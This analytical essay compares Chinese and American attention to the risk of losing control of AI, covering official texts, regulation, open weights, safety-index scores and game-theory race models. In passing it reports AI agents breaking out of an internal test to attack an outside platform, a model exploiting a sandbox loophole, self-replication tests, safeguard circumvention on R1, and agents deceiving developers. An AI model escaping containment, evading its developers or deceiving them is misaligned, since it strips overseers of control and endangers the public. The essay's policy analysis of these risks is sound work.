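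Outside evidence suggests that the safeguards on some Chinese models have been weak. When American government testers used standard methods to get around the safeguards of a 2025 version of R1, it gave harmful responses 94 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for similar American models. The testers' government wants the world to buy American AI, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. The result concerns misuse, so it gives little information about whether the model would pursue aims of its own.

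A company that publishes nothing about loss of control may still be testing for it carefully, but nobody outside the company can find out. Anthropic wrote down its argument that its models were probably safe, so METR could criticise it. Outsiders have no comparable document from DeepSeek or Alibaba to examine.

### The *Qiushi* essay

The strongest official warning so far came on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) is mostly a conventional account of global AI governance. But in one sentence, Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

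The sentence comes at the end of a passage on risks that cross borders. Qing Yuan lists faked recordings of politicians, AI-driven attacks on city water and power systems, and military algorithms that could escalate a conflict by misjudging it, then presents the loss of human control as even more alarming. Qing Yuan concludes that no country can handle any of these dangers alone.

The recommendations are much milder than the diagnosis. Qing Yuan wants laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, with AI always under human control. Qing Yuan also wants safety red lines, but does not specify where to draw them, and wants industry to have room to experiment. The essay does not call for a pause, slower development or a limit on automated AI research.

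The proposals for cooperation address the warning even less. Because rival powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan would start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and loss of control is not among them. A reader in Washington could reasonably ask why a danger to human survival should come later than these. The essay blames "individual countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs, and argues that falling trust has held up work on military AI and joint risk assessment.

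The meaning of "intelligence explosion" is uncertain here. The Chinese phrase is *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), which jacquesthibs reports some Chinese readers take as a looser "intelligence burst". I. J. Good's idea is more usually translated as *zhineng baozha* (智能爆炸), which uses the word for a literal explosion. Qing Yuan might therefore have meant only a period of very fast progress. But the essay describes advanced agents as showing signs of continual self-evolution, and the governance framework had named recursive self-improvement two months earlier, so the stronger meaning seems more likely. The warning about human survival is clear either way.

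Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs says others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. These readings are compatible. The Party's Central Committee publishes *Qiushi*, so the journal's editors would be unlikely to print such a claim if the leadership found it unacceptable, but no ministry has to act on an essay published there.

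Some signs suggest that the sentence was deliberate. On 27 November the journal's website ran the essay's account of the dangers as a shorter piece, including the sentence on human survival. Qing Yuan also presents the recommendations as an application of Xi Jinping's speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. In that speech, as quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always" under human control. He called the dangers "endogenous and derivative risks", which is far vaguer than Qing Yuan's sentence. The Party is at least willing to let people discuss an AI catastrophe in its own journal, but it hasn't yet based a policy on the idea.

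### Other official and public views

In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that set out six categories of AI risk. Lee recounts that Chen began with political security and warned that a convincing fake recording of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. Chen called for stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, and more home-grown technology.

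When Amodei called for a slowdown that month, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and Chinese state media called it a Cold War playbook. Two months later *Qiushi* printed a warning as grave as his. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the ministry was rejecting an American proposal to slow down, and Qing Yuan did not propose slowing down. But officials who fully accepted the warning would have found it harder to dismiss the proposal.

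Many people in China are calm for a simpler reason: they have confidence in the state. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. That much power over its networks gives a government an advantage in an emergency. But it would still have to notice the problem, and a system that hid what it was doing might give it no reason to act. It also couldn't cut off the internet in other countries where copies of the system were running.

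### A national law?

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, said the government would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law and create safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems. This could close the gap in the registration rules, because a model's life cycle includes its training and its use inside the company.

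每经网, a business news site, reported the plans in detail. Regulators would review the rules regularly and change any that no longer worked. Companies would get transition periods and "regulatory sandboxes", supervised trials of new products with more room for error. The government would "push" developers to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative, though Wang's wording does not make this a legal duty. The specific harms in the report are mostly familiar ones, such as lost jobs, deepfakes, privacy leaks and emotional dependence on chatbots.

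According to Sina Finance, Wang connected the plans with several AI safety incidents around the world that year, and said that a Chinese model had helped to deal with one of them. Wang took the incidents as evidence that countries needed to warn each other about risks and vulnerabilities. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上"安全阀"* (2026) went further and presented the planned law as China's answer to the break-in at Hugging Face.

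The law may still be a long way off. Wang gave no date for it, and the State Council left an AI law off its 2025 legislative plan after including one in its plans for 2023 and 2024.

### Open weights

Openness has become part of China's national strategy. The Wire China quotes Xi urging his audience at the conference in July to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Wang repeated in November that China would continue to encourage open development. A study cited by 凤凰网 found that Chinese open models had 17.1 per cent of worldwide downloads over the previous year, ahead of America's 15.8 per cent. Developers had built more than 170,000 other models from Alibaba's Qwen alone.

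This makes China's safety policy much harder to carry out, because nearly all its tools work only when somebody runs the model as a service. The regulator can order a Chinese company to fix or withdraw a chatbot, and the company can build a circuit breaker into it. Neither measure affects a copy running on a private server in another country, whose owner can remove the circuit breaker and retrain the model to ignore its safeguards.

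Version 2.0 of the governance framework acknowledges part of the problem, in what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It warns that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones, and that a fault in one model could spread to all the models built from it. It proposes stronger assessments of how such faults spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

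The models' value makes restraint harder. In September the Chinese commentator Zhou Li celebrated three open-weight models, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. He reported that GLM-5.3 had come first in a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic had kept the first Mythos model from the public because of abilities of this kind. Zhou treats GLM-5.3's result as a national triumph, but a security official could equally see it as a warning. One narrow test does not make GLM-5.3 more dangerous than Mythos 5, and Epoch AI still estimated that open models were well behind in cybersecurity as a whole.

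There are also good arguments for openness. Fudan's researchers could test self-replication because they had the weights of both models, which a closed company would not have given them. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, made a political argument for openness in a blog post that spread widely in September (quoted in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu fears that a few companies will keep the most advanced AI for themselves, does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it, and wants it to be open and cheap for everyone. Open release reduces that danger, but developers cannot withdraw an open model that turns out to be unsafe, so the fear of concentrated control and the fear of losing control call for opposite policies.

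Beijing started to reconsider in the summer, when the Commerce Ministry consulted leading developers about limiting foreign access or even barring public release. The Wire China's article points out that officials have no reliable way to measure dangerous abilities. They may therefore set any such limit in the wrong place, and a model they allow by mistake will spread around the world permanently. Later in the year Beijing announced draft export controls, which Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw as a possible turn away from open weights.

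The purpose of these measures is uncertain. A trade ministry has led the talks, which have mainly concerned foreign access, so Beijing may care more about protecting valuable technology than preventing an accident. A ban on foreign downloads would do little to prevent loss of control inside China. A rule requiring tests for deception and self-replication before any open release would be much clearer evidence of concern about that risk. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still available to download.

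### If it happened in China

Suppose a Chinese company's agents had broken out of an internal test and attacked an outside platform, as OpenAI's did in July. The governance framework offers advice on agents and emergency stops, but the company would have been free to ignore it. Tests like the Shanghai laboratory's, which cover collusion and self-replication, might have given some warning, but no one would have been required to run them beforehand. The company would not have had to register the model, because it had not yet offered it to the public.

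A strict reporting duty could apply after the event. Since November 2025, companies that run networks in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, generally within four hours, which is far sooner than California's AI law usually requires. But the Chinese rule applies only when a network or its data is harmed, whatever the AI was trying to do. If the agents had deceived their developers without breaking into anything, the company could have kept it to itself. The incident reporting that Wang described would cover such a case only if the new law makes reporting compulsory and defines an incident broadly enough to include an AI system that evades its developers' control.

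## Do the two countries' different aims explain their different attention to the risk?

Some people argue that American developers pay attention to loss of control because they are trying to build AGI, and that China pays less attention to it because it mostly wants AI to do useful work. Whether China does pay less attention depends on what one counts. American companies publish far more tests of whether their models might escape control than Chinese companies do. But Chinese official documents of 2026 name the danger more plainly than the White House does, and neither national government requires developers to test for it. The difference that needs explaining is therefore mostly between companies.

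### How an aim could affect attention

A company that wants AGI trains the most capable models it can afford, and a capable model can misbehave in ways that a weak one can't. OpenAI had agents able to organise an attack among themselves, which is how it found out that agents may do this. If aims affect attention in this way, attention to the risk should rise at any company whose models become capable enough, even one that only wants to sell coding tools.

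In 2026 that began to happen in China. An American security firm said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which testers run a model (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). Thorbecke also cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by Liang Wenfeng, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that several companies had changed their practice by 1 December. Tencent published an 81-page system card (a document describing a model and its tests) for its Hy4 model, becoming the first major Chinese AI company to include outside evaluations of frontier risks. DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before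 releasing the weights in stages.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu already wanted AGI before they took these steps, so a change of aim probably did not cause them. More capable models are a more likely cause, but the same companies were also under pressure from the September governance framework and the plans for a national law in November. Foreign customers may be pressing them too, since Chinese laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

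A country's aim could also affect its attention to the risk by shaping what people expect of AI. Someone who expects AI to become far more capable than people has a reason to worry about control before any model has misbehaved. In Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Matt Sheehan says that AGI has always been the "anchor" for American views of AI, so Americans ask whether AGI is close after every safety incident and every solved mathematics problem. China's leaders, he says, judge new evidence without already having AGI in mind.

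Jacques Thibodeau, who posts as jacquesthibs, thinks Chinese companies expect AGI but not superintelligence, and suspects that this shapes their view of risk. The Asia Society similarly heard that Chinese laboratories define AGI as "smart enough to do human work", not as a conscious or godlike system. A system that can only match a good employee sounds no harder to manage than a person.

Neither observation comes from a survey, and Alibaba's chief executive is not the only exception. Logogram recounts that Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence wrote in 2015 about a "superbrain" that might improve itself and surpass people. But Huang has consistently put the arrival of AGI at around 2045, while Anthropic told the White House to expect its equivalent by early 2027. People who think the danger is twenty years away have less reason to write an emergency procedure this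 year.

A country's aims could also shape which problems its regulators notice. Officials in a country focused on applying AI will mostly deal with problems that arise when AI is used. China's binding rules, which mostly concern content, fit this explanation well. So does the state security minister's September essay, which did not mention human extinction, according to *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026).

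On this account, Chinese officials should rarely discuss loss of control, but recently they have discussed it a good deal. China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan already listed AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. The LessWrong post *emergency response measures for catastrophic ai risk* infers that officials think AI could plausibly cause mass casualties soon. The listing is weak evidence for this, since emergency plans also cover unlikely events, and the *Qiushi* essay is better evidence.

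The spread of agents may explain part of the change. Once factories and the public use systems that act by themselves, an agent that exceeds its instructions becomes a practical problem in using AI. A legal scholar explained the governance framework's new appendix on agents in this way. A country could come to worry about losing control of AI simply by applying it widely.

The last possibility is that a race for AGI makes people both more aware of the risk and more hasty. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticises a "plan C" favoured by the American blogger Scott Alexander. Under this plan, careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, use the lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin objects that in practice this is the same as an openly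 nationalist call to race. People who fear AI have a reason to build it quickly if they also believe that somebody worse is close behind.

This reasoning also appears in China. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher whose blog post spread widely in September, expects AI to match his programming skills within a year. According to Zhang, he keeps working on it because other companies' models would end his career even if he worked less hard or sabotaged the training. Liu was worried about jobs and concentrated power rather than runaway AI, but he reached the same conclusion as the believers in plan C.

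If awareness of the risk and haste do increase together, some of the companies building AI fastest should also give the strongest warnings, as Anthropic does. It would also mean that when one country warns more than another, this is weak evidence that it is more cautious.

### Explanations that do not depend on aims

Chinese companies may worry less because their models are weaker. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance.

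The effect of distance from the frontier can be separated from that of aims, because DeepSeek and Zhipu want AGI but lack the chips to lead. They have published much less about loss of control than the American leaders, so wanting AGI is clearly not enough by itself to make a company attend to the risk. But distance from the frontier doesn't fully explain the difference either. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when its best model was far weaker than the Chinese models of 2025. If capability alone prompted such policies, several Chinese companies should have had one by the end of 2025, but METR's list included none. Anthropic probably moved early because its founders already expected very powerful AI, which suggests that expectations matter too.

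Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute offers a different reason why a company might want AGI and still neglect the danger. He told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers, who can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and build on their work. This is sensible for methods that American companies publish, but those companies keep some of what they learn to themselves, and a follower still has to look for faults in its own model.

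The two political systems also differ in who can raise an alarm. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote publicly that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The post had 170 million views when Smith (2026) reproduced it in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with him and gave a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. Liu, by contrast, broke off a sentence about a communist future because he worried that the censors would not pass it.

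Chinese readers do hear about the danger. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, published in AI Frontiers, examined more than 60 mainland media sources that discussed four Western essays on advanced AI. The Chinese summaries were mostly urgent and credible, but they often avoided the rivalry with the United States and the Party's control. Logogram finds that Chinese experts have considerable freedom on subjects where the leadership has not settled its view. Censorship is therefore more likely to stop an employee from accusing a national champion of recklessness than a professor from discussing rogue AI. That would help explain why the best-known Chinese warnings come from senior scholars and officials, and why a company might test its models without publishing the results.

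American researchers also have more places to work on the problem. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the podcast host Nathan Labenz argues that China lacks the kind of non-profit sector in which a few people can persuade one rich donor to fund an unpopular idea for a decade. He credits that kind of sector with producing essentially the whole Western field of AI safety. Researchers' attitudes may differ too. In *Mandate of AI*, a Chinese-born writer describes meeting many AI researchers on a nine-day tour in April and finding them intensely focused on the technology. People in Silicon Valley often think of humanity's fate as their responsibility, but these researchers did not seem to.

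Labenz's point is a good reason to accept the claim in the title of Thibodeau's earlier post, "The Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China". Much of what has worked in the United States depends on donors, independent evaluators and employees who can resign publicly. A campaigner using the same methods in Beijing would find few donors and have to be careful whom to criticise. But some of the playbook does seem to transfer. Tencent's outside evaluations and Zhipu's staged release are familiar Western practices, and neither needed a public campaign inside China.

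Finally, Chinese companies and officials may both assume that the state will deal with the problem. A company that expects instructions has little reason to write its own rules, and an official who can close a company down may feel calm about what it is building. If so, officials would write warnings while companies waited, and companies would move quickly once the official line became clear. The flurry of safety measures in the autumn fits this explanation, but it could also be the effect of stronger models.

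### Measuring both countries by one yardstick

The most detailed comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six fields. Seven experts graded the companies in each field, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table leaves out the French company Mistral, which came last with 0.33.

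| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 0.88 | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | F | F |
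| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F |

The American companies score 1.78 on average and the Chinese companies 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, both American, is about twice the gap between the two averages. The companies' aims do not explain their scores well. Meta says superintelligence is in sight but gets an F for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very advanced AI. In China, DeepSeek puts AGI ahead of products but scores lower than Alibaba, which runs shops and a cloud business.

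The individual fields are more informative than the totals. Zhipu and Alibaba do better than Meta and xAI on current harms, which include privacy, watermarks and performance on safety benchmarks. But all three Chinese companies fail on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities. One would expect this if Chinese companies mainly follow regulators who attend to AI already in use. The reviewers attribute the Chinese ratings largely to the country's regulations, and criticise the companies for "complete passivity" in leaving the most advanced risks to the government.

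The index also supports the idea that awareness of the risk and haste occur together. The four highest-scoring companies have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold.

The index has weaknesses that probably lower the Chinese scores. It relies largely on what companies publish, so companies get no credit for private tests. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. Another is taking part in a reporting scheme set up by the G7, to which China does not belong. Only one of the seven experts, Yi Zeng, works in China. The institute also campaigns against extreme risks and organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. It stopped collecting evidence months before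 Tencent's system card and the other measures that autumn.

A count cited by Thorbecke also suggests that disclosure was rare until then. Of 857 model releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026, apparently all Chinese, about 31 (3.6 per cent) came with a safety report from the developer. She does not name the analysis behind the count or give an American figure, and a count like this gives minor variants the same weight as flagship models.

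Research has grown much faster than disclosure. Labenz cites a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, in which Chinese papers on the subject rose from a couple a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026. He uses his own estimate to compare this with the United States, so the count is better evidence of growth in China than of the gap between the countries. The count also doesn't measure the papers' quality or whether companies use them. Still, the government was promoting applications throughout those years, so its main aim can hardly explain a rise of that size.

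Surveys help less, because the ones that cover both countries don't ask about this risk. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83 per cent said yes, and in the United States 39 per cent did. The Chinese sample was more urban and better off than the country's population as a whole. People who like AI products may also still fear a system that escapes control.

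The best-known survey of researchers, conducted in 2016, is evidence against Thibodeau's impression. Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. About a fifth replied, or 352 people. The middle estimate was 30 years among those who had taken their first degree in Asia and 74 years among those who had taken it in North America. Many of the Asian graduates may have been working in America, and forecasts have changed since ChatGPT. But the answers are a reason to doubt that Chinese researchers have a lasting cultural disbelief in very advanced AI.

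### Companies and governments compared

American companies and the American government disagreed about the risk in September 2026, which suggests that national aims don't determine attention to it. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, while Trump denounced attempts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy", which, as Lee points out, put him on the same side as Beijing. Aims can still explain the difference if each actor is considered separately. The companies want AGI and worry about controlling it, while the government wants to stay ahead of China and worries about delay.

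That version fails in China. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot want AGI, so they should have paid more attention to loss of control than a government devoted to applications. Instead, official and Party texts went further in 2026 than most companies' practice. The comparison is slightly unfair, because writing an essay takes much less work than running a testing programme. Some founders look more concerned if one compares only statements. Tang Jie, for example, recently said that self-improving AI would need international cooperation to keep the whole world safe. But the wait for official direction explains the Chinese pattern better than the aims do.

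Aims therefore explain a modest part of the difference in attention to the risk between American and Chinese companies, and very little of the difference between the governments. Aims matter mainly because they affect what people expect of AI. Anthropic's founders expected AI to become dangerous and wrote rules for it before they had a dangerous model. American non-profits and employees then kept up the pressure. Whatever Chinese companies thought about AGI, they had weaker models and fewer outside critics, and they could wait for a regulator to act.

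Part of what looks like an effect of different aims may come from different resources. In a passage Thompson quotes, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that each country imagines the AGI that suits what it already has. Americans have plenty of chips and imagine a sudden explosion of software, while Chinese scientists have fewer chips but a strong robotics industry, and imagine slower progress through machines that learn from the physical world. If Qian is right, the chip shortage holds Chinese models back and makes a sudden loss of control seem less likely.

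A country's attention can also change while its main aims stay the same. In *How China became climate-pilled* (2026), Chan argues that Chinese policymakers reached a turning point on climate change in the late 2000s and now believe the danger is real. China still wanted growth and factories. Chan thinks AI safety must likewise become a domestic priority instead of a foreign demand, and a serious accident with a Chinese AI agent might do more to make it one than American warnings would.

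## When is it in a rival's interest to be cautious?

Governments, like companies, may fear losing control of AI and still rush to develop it because they expect a rival to do so. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this reasoning holds.

### The race model

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team that cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.9 raises its score by 0.1 and, if it wins, runs a 10 per cent risk of disaster.

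In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins safely, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

They then look for the Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Disaster is less likely at this equilibrium when enmity is lower and when skill matters more than cutting corners. Extra teams usually make it more likely. For two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1, neither of which knows its own capability or the other's, the formulas give a 50 per cent risk of disaster if enmity (e) is 1, and no risk if it is 0.5.

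Information about rivals' capabilities can increase the danger. If both teams in this race learn both capabilities, the risk at e = 1 rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader that knows its rival is close takes fewer precautions. This result does not justify hiding evidence that AI is dangerous, since every team in the model already knows the risks.

The model assumes that one team wins outright, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. It also assumes that the teams agree on how risky each level of safety is, an assumption that fits the United States and China poorly.

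### A two-country example

A simpler version with two countries and invented numbers shows how much depends on e. Each country develops AI either carefully or fast, and this time the risk depends on both choices. The chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if both are careful, 30 per cent if only one is fast and 40 per cent if both are fast. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a lone fast country wins 90 per cent of the time.

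If both are careful, they avoid catastrophe 95 per cent of the time. Each country then has an even chance of winning, worth 1, or losing, worth 1 − e, for an average of 1 − 0.5e. Its expected value is therefore 0.95(1 − 0.5e). The same method gives the other rows.

| This country | Its rival | Expected value | e = 0.2 | e = 0.4 | e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.95(1 − 0.5e) | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
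| Fast | Careful | 0.7(1 − 0.1e) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Careful | Fast | 0.7(1 − 0.9e) | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Fast | Fast | 0.6(1 − 0.5e) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Against a fast rival, caution is better when 0.7 − 0.63e is greater than 0.6 − 0.3e, which is true when e is below about 0.30. Against a careful rival, caution is better when 0.95 − 0.475e is greater than 0.7 − 0.07e, which is true when e is below about 0.62.

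Below 0.30, a country should be careful whatever its rival does. Above 0.62, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each should go fast whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both were careful. Between the two values, a country should be careful only if it expects its rival to be careful. Both countries being careful and both going fast are then stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on whether they trust each other.

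The trust countries need varies greatly within that middle range. At e = 0.4, caution is in a country's interest if it thinks its rival is at least 27 per cent likely to be cautious. At e = 0.6, the threshold is 93 per cent.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the think tank RAND, reaches nearly the same upper boundary with a different model. In that model, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from going fast alone exceeds the shared harm from the added risk. With the example's odds of winning, that gain is 0.4e. If the harm is 0.25, matching the 25 points of extra risk, the boundary is e = 0.625. But the model has no range in which caution is the better choice whatever the rival does. Once one country goes fast, both bear the full harm, so the other loses nothing more by going fast too.

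*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more pessimistic and treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma throughout. In its model, each country wants as much AI capability as possible relative to its rival, and alignment work slows a country down. But the formula for each country's goals has no term for catastrophe, on the grounds that strategic defeat is immediate while misalignment is a later danger. A country with those goals would neglect alignment even if it had no rival, so the result is of little help in judging whether fear of catastrophe could restrain a real country.

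### When one country doubts the danger

If e is 0.4 for both countries, and one of them believes that catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance whatever anyone does, that country goes fast whether its rival is careful or fast. By its own estimates, going fast against a careful rival is worth 0.95, compared with 0.79 for being careful. Against a fast rival, going fast is worth 0.79 and being careful 0.63.

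The other country still believes the original risk estimates. It sees that its rival will go fast, so it goes fast too, because going fast gives it 0.48 and staying careful gives it 0.45. By its own estimate, the chance of catastrophe has risen from 5 to 40 per cent, even though neither country has become more hostile.

A worried country therefore has a selfish reason to give a sceptical rival good evidence of the risk. But a small increase in the rival's concern would not be enough to change its choice. If the rival still put the risk of careful development at 1 per cent, it would switch to caution only once it put the risk of going fast alone above 17.5 per cent.

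The evidence also has to show that precautions work. A country that thought catastrophe had a 50 per cent chance whatever anyone did would go fast, just like the sceptic, because caution would lose it the race without making it safer. Reports of agents breaking out of tests could make officials fatalistic as easily as cautious, unless they come with evidence that better isolation or more time for research reduces the risk.

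If a sceptical country becomes convinced of the risks, its rival will not slow down in response unless it knows about the change. Abraham and colleagues therefore call for "common knowledge" of the risks, meaning that each side knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Each side has reason to distrust the other's warnings, because a country gains by frightening a competitor into slowing down needlessly. Tests that Chinese researchers run themselves, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory's, should therefore do more to persuade Beijing than warnings from an American chief executive.

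### Does wanting to apply AI lower e?

A country that mainly wants AI for its factories and hospitals might not mind much if someone else develops the best model. It could buy access, copy the methods or download an open version a few months later. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI, not a sprint to a single AGI. If officials believe that, a rival's early success harms them less and their e is lower.

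One country with a low e can help both. Suppose China's e is 0.25 and America's is 0.5. China is careful whatever the United States does, so if the United States knows this, it does best to be careful too. If America's e were 0.8, the United States would go fast anyway, and China's restraint would only lower the risk from 40 per cent to 30.

The repeated version of the RAND model suggests another benefit of caution, because countries earn ordinary returns from AI in every round until AGI arrives. If AGI is unlikely in any one round, these returns matter more than the final prize, and cooperation is easier when steady development earns more than rushing. It is uncertain whether steady development does earn more. Careful work might produce more reliable tools for a steel mill, but a laboratory that rushes out a better coding model may win the customers.

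A country that mainly wants to apply AI may still feel unsafe if a rival reaches AGI first. It cannot apply the winner's models if it is cut off from them, and good factory software will not protect it from a rival with overwhelming cyber weapons. Export controls probably raise China's e by threatening its access to models, and American talk about how to use a victory probably raises it by suggesting a military threat. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei urged democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese official who read the essay would have good reason to fear an American win, even if Beijing cared little about inventing AGI itself.

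So a focus on application probably lowers China's e, but only to the extent that Beijing expects to remain secure and keep its access to AI if it comes second. Nobody has measured e for either government. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

### If one country is ahead

The example treats the countries as equals, but the best American models are some months ahead of the best Chinese ones. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when all competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. It could reach complete safety by doubling its lead or halving its enmity.

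That gives some support to strategies like "plan C", which spend a lead on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a similar strategy for the United States in 2024. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that he assumed China would not start a war to prevent an American victory and that Washington would use the lead to make AI safe. The second assumption is doubtful under a president who treats any delay as help for China.

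*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models such a race between two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one pattern of play, the firm behind always races. The leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. Even a self-interested leader may therefore slow down on its own, though not for long if a rival is close behind.

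However, it has to know how far along its rival is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make this sort of pacing harder to sustain. Unreleased models that companies use internally are one example.

### *The Manhattan Trap*

Advocates of a race to superintelligence assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would still be a mistake. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose would have reason to attack the project or steal its results. AI could give one country such an advantage only by improving very suddenly, since other countries could otherwise keep pace, and sudden improvement would make it hardest to control. Even if people did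 control it, a handful of Americans would hold enough power to end the democracy that the project was meant to defend.

They call the result a "trust dilemma", like the middle range of the example. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Going by their description, if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, it makes sense for a country to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same, so checks on an agreement need not be perfect.

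The illustration assumes a very large gain from cooperation. Katzke and Futerman treat being at a rival's mercy as no better than extinction, so e is 1. In the two-country example, going fast is then the best choice unless the risk from one fast country exceeds 47 per cent. They say a "non-negligible" probability of war, loss of control or political breakdown would be enough, which is a much lower threshold.

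The difference comes from what counts as caution. In the example, two cautious countries are still competing, and one of them will lose. Katzke and Futerman mean an agreement in which neither country builds superintelligence, so neither loses. At e = 1, going fast alone in the example is worth 0.63. A government would refuse that gamble if it valued the present situation at more than 0.63 on the same scale. A government that mainly wants to survive would probably refuse, while one that wants to dominate the world might not. The conclusion of *The Manhattan Trap* depends on its assumption that governments are of the first kind.

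Whether caution is in a government's interest also depends on what it expects its rival to do. In a case the paper describes, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, so it builds it. If it were confident that China would hold back, it would have no reason to accept the 10 per cent risk.

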